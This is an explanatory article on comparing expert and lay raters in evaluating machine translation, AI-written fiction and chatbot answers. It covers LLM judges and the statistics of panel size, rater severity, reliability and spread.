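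The table covers the 299 sentences originally written in Chinese. The rest had been translated into Chinese from English, which seemed to make them easier for the machines. The scores come from TrueSkill, which turns rankings into points, and higher scores are better.

| | Professional translators | Language-processing researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 2.247 | 1.324 |
| Microsoft | 1.197 | 0.940 |
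| Google | −3.461 | −2.268 |
| Human lead over Microsoft | 1.050 | 0.384 |
| Is that lead statistically significant? | Yes | No |
| Agreement within the group (kappa) | 0.254 | 0.130 |

Both groups ranked the translations in the same order. But under Microsoft's definition, the professionals' rankings count against human parity and the researchers' rankings support it. The split also reflects a weakness in the definition, because a non-significant difference doesn't show that two translations are equally good.

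TrueSkill scores move further apart when raters are more consistent, which could explain part of the professionals' wider gap but doesn't seem to explain all of it. In the professionals' ratings, the human translations lead Microsoft's by 18% of the distance between the best and worst translations, compared with 11% in the researchers' ratings.

Toral and colleagues had also expected the researchers' scores to have wider confidence intervals than the professionals', but the total width of the three intervals was almost the same, at 3.076 for the researchers and 3.066 for the professionals. The researchers' interval was 16% wider for the human translation but 11% narrower for Microsoft's. The researchers also made 17% more comparisons, which should have narrowed their intervals by 7% or 8% if both groups were equally noisy.

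The evidence for a difference in agreement is weaker than the table suggests. Its kappas cover only the 18 documents that all five raters completed. Over all 49 documents, kappa was 0.265 for the professionals and 0.196 for the two researchers who finished. One of the two professionals was a native English speaker and none of the researchers was, so a better command of English may explain some of the gap.

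Cases where the human translation was poor are better evidence that the professionals were right, because they show that the professionals weren't simply loyal to human translators. One such translation, about an event on the history of a Los Angeles library, left out the words for "downtown" and "history". Both professionals ranked it below Microsoft's version, while two of the three researchers ranked the versions equal.

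### Ten sets of translations, rated by crowd workers and professionals

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google made a much larger comparison. For each of two language pairs, they took ten sets of translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. People had written three of the German sets and two of the English ones. Crowd workers and professional translators scored the translations on the same scale from 0 to 6, and both groups could see the surrounding document.

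| | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | |
| Average of the ten sets | 5.06 | 4.01 |
| SD of the ten averages | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Best human translation | 5.31 (1st) | 5.16 (1st) |
| Paraphrased human translation | 5.04 (5th) | 4.32 (3rd) |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 (3rd) | 3.95 (4th) |
| **Chinese to English** | | |
| Average of the ten sets | 5.02 | 4.05 |
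| SD of the ten averages | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| First human translation | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) |
| Second human translation | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 (1st) | 4.03 (3rd) |

The crowd workers' ratings were about one point higher in both language pairs, which alone would not change a ranking. The small gaps between their averages are a more serious problem, especially for Chinese to English, where the machine translation in first place leads the human translation in second by only 0.02 points.

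For English to German, the two groups ranked the ten sets in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. For Chinese to English, the correlation was only 0.33. The professionals' scores for the eight Chinese-to-English machines lie within 0.14 points of one another, so the exact order of those machines means little. But unlike the crowd workers, the professionals rated both human translations well above all eight machines.

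The paraphrased German translation is a useful test because its writers deliberately used synonyms and different sentence structures. Professionals rated it above every machine translation, but WMT's official raters, a mixture of researchers and translators, ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source.

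Professionals might simply prefer the way other professionals write. To find the reasons for the scores, Freitag and colleagues had a separate group of professionals mark every error. A major error added 5 penalty points, most minor errors added 1, a minor punctuation error added 0.1, and a sentence too garbled to analyse added 25. In the German translations, mistranslations added an average of 1.29 points per segment for the machines and 0.30 for the two ordinary human translations. Another bilingual reader can check a marked mistranslation more easily than a bare score of 4. The professionals also penalized people more than machines for adding material that wasn't in the source (0.07 points versus 0.03).

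Different people produced the error counts and the professionals' 0-to-6 scores, but the two methods ranked the systems in almost the same order. They agreed much less on individual segments, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. The professional ratings were therefore better for comparing systems than for comparing individual segments.

### Trained writers and general readers of AI prose

It is less obvious that the experts' standard should prevail in fiction than in translation, where a mistranslation is wrong even if every reader likes it. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions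 and sample excerpts. For 30 living authors, the researchers also further trained (fine-tuned) GPT-4o on each author's complete works.

The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited through Prolific then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Three writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair, choosing the better-written passage or the one closer to the author's style. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means raters favoured the AI passages, and the percentages show the share of choices that went to them.

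| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, writing quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Prompted models, closeness to style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Fine-tuned model, writing quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Fine-tuned model, closeness to style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

These odds ratios make the preferences look more extreme than they were. They divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage 74% of the time, the first odds are 0.74 / 0.26 and the second are 0.26 / 0.74, so the ratio is 8.1. The share p follows from the odds ratio OR as

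p = √OR / (1 + √OR)

which reproduces the four shares that Chakrabarty and colleagues give for the fine-tuned model.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a larger preference among the experts, who favoured human writing over prompted models in 82.7% of cases. This matches 124 of the 150 pairs, so the figure probably counts the majority verdict of the three experts on each pair.

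The trained writers preferred the human passages to those from the prompted models, while general readers preferred the models' passages, so a publisher's conclusion about which were better would depend on which group it consulted. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, general readers by a wider margin.

The writers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. On writing quality, their kappa was 0.41 for the prompted models and 0.67 for the fine-tuned one, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for the general readers. The general readers' choices were still not just noise, since random choices would have favoured the AI passages half the time, not 70%. A group can have a real preference even when kappa is 0, as would happen if every reader had a 70% chance of preferring the AI passage in every pair.

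The two groups seem to have responded to different things. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The trained writers chose prompted passages less often when the detector flagged them more strongly, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers didn't penalize such passages. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges mostly explained their choices in terms of flow, organization and clarity, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives.

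*The Reader is the Metric (2025)* lists earlier studies with a similar split, in which ordinary readers preferred AI texts and literary experts preferred human ones. The human writers in those studies also varied, from average people to famous authors, so the raters' expertise wasn't the only difference.

The trained writers are the more valid raters for a prize that rewards craft, while the general readers are more valid for predicting what people will enjoy. But a 450-word passage is a short test of enjoyment. A cliché that nobody minds once may become irritating over a whole novel, or in the tenth story that contains it. The writers have presumably read more, so they could be reacting as ordinary readers eventually would, but the experiment can't show whether they are.

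The writers' preferences may also reflect a taste they share with the other writers, who trained in similar programmes and wrote all the human passages. That taste can't have been overwhelming, since the writers doing the rating preferred the fine-tuned model.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred AI passages. Some came to doubt their own judgment, and some began to define good writing by an author's process and intentions instead of the text. People may reasonably value process and intentions, but a blind rating of a passage doesn't measure them.

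### What users know and experts may miss

The case for lay raters is strongest when the answer has to be useful to them. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared the criteria that three groups wrote for judging AI answers: experts in nutrition and mathematics teaching, people who had sought such experts' help, and five language models. All of them wrote criteria after seeing only the prompt and revised them after seeing an answer.

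The experts wanted accurate facts, no misconceptions and lasting educational value, while lay users cared more about whether an answer was well presented and easy to use right away. The models mostly generated procedural checks, such as whether the answer followed the prompt.

Suppose someone asks for a week of meals that will lower their cholesterol. An expert may prefer an answer that explains each food choice, so that the person can plan their own meals later. One of the dietitians who compared GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 gave almost the same reason for a preference. But if the person wants a shopping list and stops reading after the second paragraph, the more educational answer may help them less. The criteria study cites research on teaching that found similar blind spots in strategies designed by experts.

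However, the dietitians and psychologists often preferred short answers in plain language, while the LLM judge tended to equate clarity with detail. One psychologist praised a brief answer because too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Working with clients teaches practitioners a lot about users, but people who ask a chatbot instead of seeing a dietitian may have different needs.

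After seeing an answer, experts added criteria in response to errors and lay users added them in response to gaps, while the models did neither. This suggests that experts could rule out wrong or dangerous answers and users could choose among the rest. A user's preference between two meal plans is good evidence of which one they would follow if both are accurate, but a preference for an inaccurate plan is mainly evidence that the error was hard to see.

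The criteria from all three sources also became more alike after they had seen an answer, because everyone wrote about features it contained. Experts' criteria are therefore most distinctive when they write them before reading an answer.

### Developers as the reference

SummEval's "experts" and the "non-experts" who ranked Chinese translations were all language-processing researchers. Whether such researchers count as experts depends on what they are rating. Knowing how summarizers tend to fail doesn't qualify them to judge whether a Chinese idiom has been translated well or whether a drug dose is safe.

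People who know a system well can also come to see its faults as normal, as SummEval's developers may have done with lower-case names. Developers who rate their own system may recognize its style even when the answers are unlabeled, and they usually have a stake in the result.

Developers' judgment can become the reference standard without anyone planning it. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-person team at an American university that was building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. One of the researchers worked alongside the team for 12 weeks in 2025. The developers first drafted criteria from online best-practice guides but found these criteria too generic. One developer guessed that such criteria would rate about six out of ten and that experts could raise this to nine. The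 team then ran workshops in which teaching experts revised the criteria.

The developers also asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers. The experts had to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied and justify each score. This soon proved too tedious, so the developers took over the rating. After working closely with the experts, they believed they knew how an expert would apply the criteria. They may have been right, but people who work well with experts can't necessarily predict their scores. The developers could have tested their belief by having both groups separately rate the same few dozen answers.

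The developers also used the scores to decide which criteria mattered. If nearly every answer got a perfect score on a criterion, they took this as a sign that the criterion might be unimportant and tried another, looking for ones that separated their chatbot from a GPT model. This is sensible if the only aim is to tell two models apart, but it is a risky way to measure quality, because a criterion can be vital even if almost every answer meets it. For example, nearly all answers might protect a student's privacy, and the rare exception could be the worst answer in the set.

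Developers who look for criteria that separate two systems can also settle on those that favour their own, even when they are honest. Szymanski and colleagues don't report that this happened, and they studied only one team. Their account does show how developers under time pressure can end up using their own impression of an expert standard instead of the standard itself.

### What an LLM judge inherits

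Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by comparing its scores with human ratings. A judge passes this test by matching the human raters' standard, including their mistakes.

If the panel that rewards polish as well as correctness were large enough for the noise in its average to disappear, a judge with the same mix of correctness, polish and noise as one of the raters would correlate at 0.89 with the panel's average and 0.45 with actual correctness. A judge that responded only to correctness, with the same amount of noise, would correlate at 0.35 with the panel's average and 0.71 with actual correctness. A researcher who validated the two judges against this panel would therefore pick the one that tracks correctness less closely.

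The study of dietitians and psychologists offers some evidence that LLM judges' standards are closer to those of lay users than to those of experts. GPT-4 compared the same pairs of answers as the experts, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to act as an expert in the field. Ten lay users per field, recruited through Prolific, also chose between the answers. The table shows how often the different raters preferred the same answer overall. Two raters choosing at random would agree half the time.

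| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 and lay users | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, and lay users | 76% | 76% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

The pattern is consistent, but the sample is small. Each field had 25 questions, and all the percentages involving GPT-4 are multiples of four, so they seem to be comparisons with each group's majority choice on each question. In that case, the expert instructions changed the net result by only one question per field, which is too little to show that they help.

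Szymanski and colleagues report a significant difference between the lay users and the experts (p < 0.0001). But when each question is counted once, GPT-4 agreed with the lay users on 40 of the 50 questions and with the experts on 31, which is only borderline evidence of a difference. The reported p-value may be so small because the analysis treated ten people's answers to the same question as independent.

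The gap between GPT-4 and the experts may also be larger than it appears in the table. If pairs of dietitians agree 75% of the time, a typical dietitian agrees with the majority of a large panel 75% to 85% of the time. If GPT-4's 64% is its agreement with the majority, that range is the fairer comparison.

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 agreed more with lay users because developers had trained it on lay people's preferences. That is plausible, but they couldn't test it. GPT-4 and the lay users may also have favored answers with the same visible features, such as detail. GPT-4's explanations often praised thorough answers and didn't mention the harmful advice that experts had noticed.

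*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) supports the same conclusion with a broader comparison. It tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets of human judgments. On graded scales, every model correlated better with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. In an explanation they call speculative, Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter standards from their field.

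The expert and non-expert ratings in JUDGE-BENCH mostly come from different datasets, so the gap may be partly due to the tasks. Experts may get the harder material, on which any judge would do worse. A model can also come fairly close to careful human ratings. On the Chinese-to-English translations from WMT 2020, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.54 with the combined human ratings, compared with 0.62 for a typical single rater. The models tested are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have more knowledge of each field. But that knowledge won't help a judge if researchers select or tune it to match raters who lack it.

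Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and models may agree because they share a bias, and that researchers may need to check the human ratings too. The team building the teaching chatbot ran this risk when they adjusted their LLM judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to those of both the experts and the developers. To the extent that the developers had misjudged what experts wanted, the adjusted judge would have repeated their mistake on every new answer.

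Szymanski and colleagues propose that LLM judges eliminate the weakest systems so that experts rate only the best. This saves money, but it assumes that the judge and the experts would eliminate the same systems. In the fiction experiment, a judge with the general readers' taste would have favoured the prompted models over the human writers. If it had kept only those models, the trained writers would not have seen the human-written passages they preferred.

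## How to compare rater groups fairly

Published comparisons of experts and lay raters usually change more than the raters. SummEval's developers had a second round of scoring and its crowd workers did not, and the English teachers had far more practice with the stories than most of the Mechanical Turk workers. A fair comparison keeps everything the same except the raters' expertise:

1. Choose good, middling and bad answers. If all of them are good, both groups' scores will bunch at the top of the scale.
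2. Test every rater's knowledge of the subject before assigning anyone to a group.
3. Give both groups the same answers, instructions, practice and time limit. Hide which system wrote each answer, and shuffle the order for each rater.
4. Have equal numbers of experts and lay raters score each answer, and have each rater score many answers.
5. Include some answers of known quality and a few exact repeats.
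6. Collect everyone's first scores before any discussion. If one group then discusses its scores, the other should too.
7. Decide how to exclude careless raters before looking at the results, and apply the same rule to both groups.

### Instructions and answers of known quality

The same instruction can mean different things to expert and lay raters. "Rate whether the advice is clinically appropriate" is fairly clear to a nurse but vague to a layperson. Stricter definitions would help, but they can also replace the judgment the researcher wants to measure. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts a study of television violence whose researchers concentrated on getting high agreement. Their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The paper recommends a small pilot, which can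 show whether raters disagree because the instructions are unclear or because their judgments differ.

Projects already plant answers of known quality to catch careless raters. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into two Namibian languages, includes 5 to 10 translations known to be good or bad in each session. Attention checks have to be obvious, but a researcher who wants to measure knowledge should plant errors that range from easy to hard to spot. The researcher can prepare two versions of an answer that differ in a single error and show each rater only one of them. Suppose the experts average 4.6 for the sound version and 2.6 for the flawed one, a gap of 2.0 points, while the lay raters average 4.8 and 4.0, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting one average from the other cancels out each group's overall severity, so the difference between the gaps reflects how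 the groups reacted to the error.

Having a rater score the same answer twice shows how consistent that rater is. The expert-judged summaries that Gillick and Liu used came from a collection with 226 pairs of identical summaries, each pair judged by a single expert. The expert gave both copies the same overall score in 119 pairs, scores one point apart in 92, and two points apart in 15. Individual experts' inconsistency alone therefore produced a typical error of about 0.58 points on the 10-point scale.

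### How many raters and how many answers

Panels of different sizes can make equally reliable groups look different. Suppose each score has a 10% chance of being an outlier, whoever gives it. A panel of n raters then produces at least one outlier with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 27% for three raters and 41% for five. SummEval had three developers and five workers rate each summary, so counting the summaries with at least one outlier from each group would make the workers look worse even if all eight people were equally reliable.

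The range from the lowest to the highest score has the same problem. With normally distributed scores, it is on average about 37% wider for five raters than for three. The SD is less sensitive, but its average is still about 6% lower for three raters than for five. If the panels are already unequal, a researcher can calculate the result for each of the ten possible trios of the five workers and average them.

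Equal panels can still be too small. *PainterBench* (2026), which has people rate drawings made by language models, wants the average score for each drawing to have a reliability of at least 0.75. That requires

k = 3(1 − ρ) / ρ

raters, rounded up, where ρ is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same drawing. The reported reliabilities imply that ρ for creativity was about 0.32 in a pilot with 30 drawings, with a lower bound of about 0.21. The first value calls for seven raters and the second for 12, and the project chose 12. In a comparison of two groups, the less reliable group should determine the number for both.

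A study may not be able to recruit as many raters as planned. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) aimed for at least five raters per translation and 15 per language pair, but couldn't find 15 for some languages and ended up with uneven numbers of ratings.

With a fixed budget, collecting more ratings per answer means rating fewer answers, and published advice on which to choose conflicts. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison of two models more reproducible.

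The best choice depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. If answers differ in quality with variance A, and scores for the same answer differ with variance W, then the average of N answers with K independent ratings each has an error variance of

A / N + W / (NK)

When the total number of ratings, NK, is fixed, the second term doesn't change and the first shrinks as N grows, so using more answers gives better estimates of the averages. But estimating the spread within answers requires more than one rating per answer. The data contain N(K − 1) independent pieces of information about that spread. For 600 ratings, this is 300 with two raters per answer, 480 with five and 540 with ten. About five raters from each group is therefore a reasonable compromise.

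A fair comparison also needs enough raters in each group. Three experts may all happen to be harsh, and having them score 1,000 answers doesn't correct for that. If rater severity has an SD of 0.5 points within each group, the difference between the averages of two groups of three has a standard error of at least 0.41 points, however many answers they rate. With 20 raters per group, the minimum is 0.16 points.

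Ignoring that the same people rated many answers makes results look more certain than they are. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons of two models using 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had rated for safety. In one comparison with 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when the calculation ignored the repeated raters and 0.045 when it accounted for them.

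### Why researchers should test expertise

People who describe themselves as experts may know no more than anyone else. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had 73 people read 48 Reddit comments each and decide whether "they" referred to a group, to a person in general (as in "any expert worth their salt") or to one specific person. Hartmann's own labels served as the correct answers and agreed well with a colleague's (kappa 0.83).

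| | People | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who listed "English language" as a skill | 41 | 68.5% |
| Other crowd workers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local linguistics students | 7 | 80.8% |

The self-declared experts did no better than the other crowd workers. Hartmann suspects that people who chose "English language" on Prolific didn't take it to mean linguistics. The local students, who had done well in linguistics classes, scored higher even though English was not their first language.

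The students' lead is not statistically significant (p = 0.104), as expected with only seven students. They also worked in a spreadsheet, while the crowd workers used an online survey, and two of the students had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that self-description failed than that the students were better.

A test of expertise has to be long enough to be reliable. Hartmann also tried selecting the best annotators from the students and self-declared experts, by excluding anyone who scored below chance on four comments that required looking up the context and then keeping the more accurate half of the rest. This kept 18 of the 41 self-declared experts but only two of the seven students, although the students' average was higher than that of the people who remained (78.5%). The four-comment test probably excluded some good annotators.

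Suppose experts get 90% of a test's yes-or-no questions right and guessers get 50%. With four questions and a pass mark of three, 95% of the experts pass, but so do 31% of the guessers. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, 93% of the experts and 5% of the guessers pass.

Even verified experts from different fields can give different results. In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020), the ratings of two lay groups correlated more strongly with journalists' ratings than with scientists' ratings, by 0.13 and 0.15. A study that used only journalists as its experts would have found closer agreement between lay raters and experts.

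### Separating severity from spread

A good analysis uses every individual score and extends the equation for a single score to two groups:

score = group average + answer's effect in that group + rater's severity + remainder

The group averages show which group is harsher overall. The researcher estimates the variance of the answer effects separately for each group, and this variance is the square of the between-answer spread. The squared within-answer spread is the sum of the severity variance and the remainder variance. Because both groups rate the same answers, the correlation between their answer effects shows whether they prefer the same ones.

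*Assessing inter-rater reliability with heterogeneous variance components models* (Martinková, Bartoš and Brabec, 2022) provides most of this model and applies it to reviews of grant proposals. The model lets the average, the between-item variance and the residual variance differ between groups. The basic version has no term for individual raters, so a researcher would have to add one for severity. Severity can be estimated only if raters score overlapping sets of answers. If each rater scores a single answer, a researcher can't distinguish a harsh rater from a bad answer.

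A reliability coefficient can hide differences between rater groups that are clear when their variances are reported separately. Suppose the between-answer variance is 1 for experts and 0.25 for lay raters, and the within-answer variance is also 1 for experts and 0.25 for lay raters. Reliability is the between-answer variance divided by the sum of the two variances, so it is 0.5 for both groups. But in standard deviations, the experts see differences between answers that are twice as large, and they disagree twice as much about each answer.

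A simpler check for unequal spread is the Brown–Forsythe test. It replaces each score with its distance from the group's median and then compares the average distances. Suppose five experts give an answer 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and five lay raters give it 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5. Both medians are 4, so the experts' distances are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the lay raters' are 3, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The averages are 0.4 and 1.0. The test statistic F divides the variation between these averages by the variation within the groups, each adjusted for the amount of data:

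F = (0.9 / 1) / (7.2 / 8) = 1.0

With ten scores, F has to exceed 5.3 to be significant at the 5% level. The lay raters' SD is almost three times the experts' (1.52 against 0.55), but ratings of one answer are not enough to show that lay raters generally disagree more.

When the raters score many answers, the researcher has to measure each rating's distance from the group's median for that answer. Using one median for all the answers would test the pooled spread instead. The test also assumes the distances are independent, which is false when the same people rate every answer.

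Scores also narrow at the top of the scale, which can look like agreement in the test. In the earlier example of five raters whose opinions were always 1 point apart, the average distance from the median falls from 1.2 for the mediocre answer to 0.2 for the best one. So if one group likes the answers more than the other, the test can find a difference in spread that comes from the scale. The ordinal model that Taylor and colleagues recommend handles this better.

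Other researchers can check these choices only if they have every rater's raw scores, labeled with an anonymous code for each rater. Pandita and colleagues say most datasets have three to five ratings per item, and researchers commonly merge these into one before publication, which erases the disagreement. The published data should also include the instructions, the expertise test results, the time each rating took, the scores of excluded raters and any scores given before a discussion.

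### How many lay raters replace one expert

If the average of n raters estimates an answer's true quality, its expected squared error is

bias² + variance / n

where the bias is the error they share, which averaging doesn't reduce, and the variance is the squared SD of their individual errors. An unbiased expert with an SD of 0.6 has an error of 0.36. The table shows the error for lay raters with an SD of 1.2 and two different biases.

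| Number of lay raters | Error with bias 0.3 | Error with bias 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 48 | 0.12 | 0.67 |

Six lay raters are enough to match the expert if their shared bias is 0.3, but no number is enough if it is 0.8, because the bias alone adds 0.64 to the mean squared error.

Replacing a panel of experts is much harder than replacing one expert. The average rating from three of these experts has an error of 0.12, and matching it takes 48 of the less biased lay raters. With four experts the error falls to 0.09, which those lay raters can approach but never reach. But real experts have biases too. If the single expert had a bias of 0.5, the average rating from three of the less biased lay raters would have a lower error.

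If a bias is the same for every answer, it doesn't affect how the answers rank, and a researcher can estimate it from answers of known quality and subtract it. Bias is more serious when it varies between answers, as when lay raters overrate only the answers whose errors they miss.

The best-known evidence that a few lay raters can replace an expert comes from simple labelling tasks. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, had ten Mechanical Turk workers rate the emotions in each of 100 news headlines, which six experts had also rated. They then checked how many workers' ratings they had to average to match a typical expert's correlation with the other experts. Pooled over all the ratings, the answer was four. It was two for anger, disgust and sadness, seven for joy and nine for surprise. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short, though extrapolating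 from the results suggests that about 15 would have been enough. (Correlations ignore any constant bias, so matching the experts' actual scores might take more workers.)

In another of their tasks, workers decided what "president" meant in 177 passages. The majority disagreed with the reference label only once, by nine votes to one, in a case where the label wrongly identified the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

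Gillick and Liu later tested a harder judgment, the overall quality of a summary, and the workers could not reproduce the experts' ranking. Gillick and Liu doubted that more workers would help, and their results suggest why. The workers rated seven of the eight systems between 1.9 and 2.6 points higher than the experts did, which is mostly constant leniency, but they rated the system that copied opening sentences 3.4 points higher. The extra point or so is a bias towards one kind of summary. Averaging can't remove that bias, but letting the workers read the articles might have reduced it.

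Results also vary with the task. In *PO-EMO* (2020), which labelled emotions in poetry, ten workers' combined labels agreed with the experts' labels at a kappa of 0.24, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.70. The experts had received more training, so prior knowledge alone doesn't explain the gap. In *Expert-Level Annotation Quality Achieved by Gamified Crowdsourcing for B-line Segmentation* (2023), by contrast, a crowd's consensus counted B-lines, a type of streak on lung ultrasound images, more accurately than the average individual expert.

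### Choosing between answers instead of scoring them

When raters choose the better of two answers, their severity affects both answers equally and cancels out. But raters may make the same choice between two terrible answers as between two excellent ones, so we can't tell from their choices which group is harsher. Comparing every pair is also slow, because n answers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for eight answers and 4,950 for a hundred.

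Best-worst scaling is a quicker alternative in which a rater picks the best and worst of four answers. These two choices rank five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown.

Alfter, Lindström Tiedemann and Volodina (2022), in *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions*, used best-worst choices to rank Swedish phrases by difficulty. The rankings from learners, language professionals and three specialists in language levels correlated with one another at 0.81 to 0.95. When the specialists instead assigned each phrase to one of six levels, they agreed exactly on only 13% to 22% of the phrases. This contrast exaggerates the advantage of best-worst choices, because the correlations compare whole groups and can stay high despite small differences. Individual specialists' best-worst rankings correlated at 0.58 to 0.86. The specialists also needed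 two to five and a half hours to rank each set of 60 phrases this way, compared with 15 to 90 minutes to assign levels.

The benefit of best-worst choices over a rating scale seems to depend on how similar the answers are. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) tested both methods with crowd workers on two sets of AI-written news summaries. In the first set, most summaries were about equally accurate, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16 for best-worst choices but only 0.04 for a five-point scale. In the second set, accuracy varied more, and alpha was 0.25 for best-worst choices and 0.22 for the scale. When workers used the five-point scale again a week later, their scores changed by an average of 0.92 points.

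Popp, Keck and colleagues estimate in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* that a study of eight texts would cost €2,297 with pairwise choices and €69 with rating scales. Most of this gap comes from their estimate that pairwise choices would need 187 participants and scales only 13. Those numbers are uncertain because only five people tested each method. Time per person is a sounder comparison, at 61 minutes for pairwise choices and 26 for scales.

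Comparing rater groups requires rating scales, because the comparison has to measure how severe each group is and how spread out its ratings are. Having raters choose between answers is a useful supplement when the answers are close in quality.

### Letting experts check the contested answers

Once a comparison has shown what lay raters can do, a mixed panel can save experts' time, for example by dividing the work by type of judgment. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (2023), laypeople seemed about as good as medical experts at spotting near-duplicate images, but the experts were better at finding wrong labels.

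Another option is to have lay raters score everything and experts check only the answers on which the lay scores differ widely. The ultrasound study partly supports this, since images that divided the experts also tended to divide the crowd (r = 0.69). But lay raters may all miss the same error, which makes the answer look uncontested. A panel of five misses an error 59% of the time if each rater has a 10% chance of noticing it, and only 3% of the time if each has a 50% chance.

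Experts should therefore also check a random sample of the uncontested answers. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are contested. Experts find serious errors in 80 of these, and in five of 100 uncontested answers chosen at random. The 800 uncontested answers then contain an estimated 40 serious errors, which brings the estimated total to 120. Without the sample, the researcher would have missed a third of that total. The estimate is rough, since the true number among the 800 could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 90, but the experts read only 300 answers instead of 1,000.
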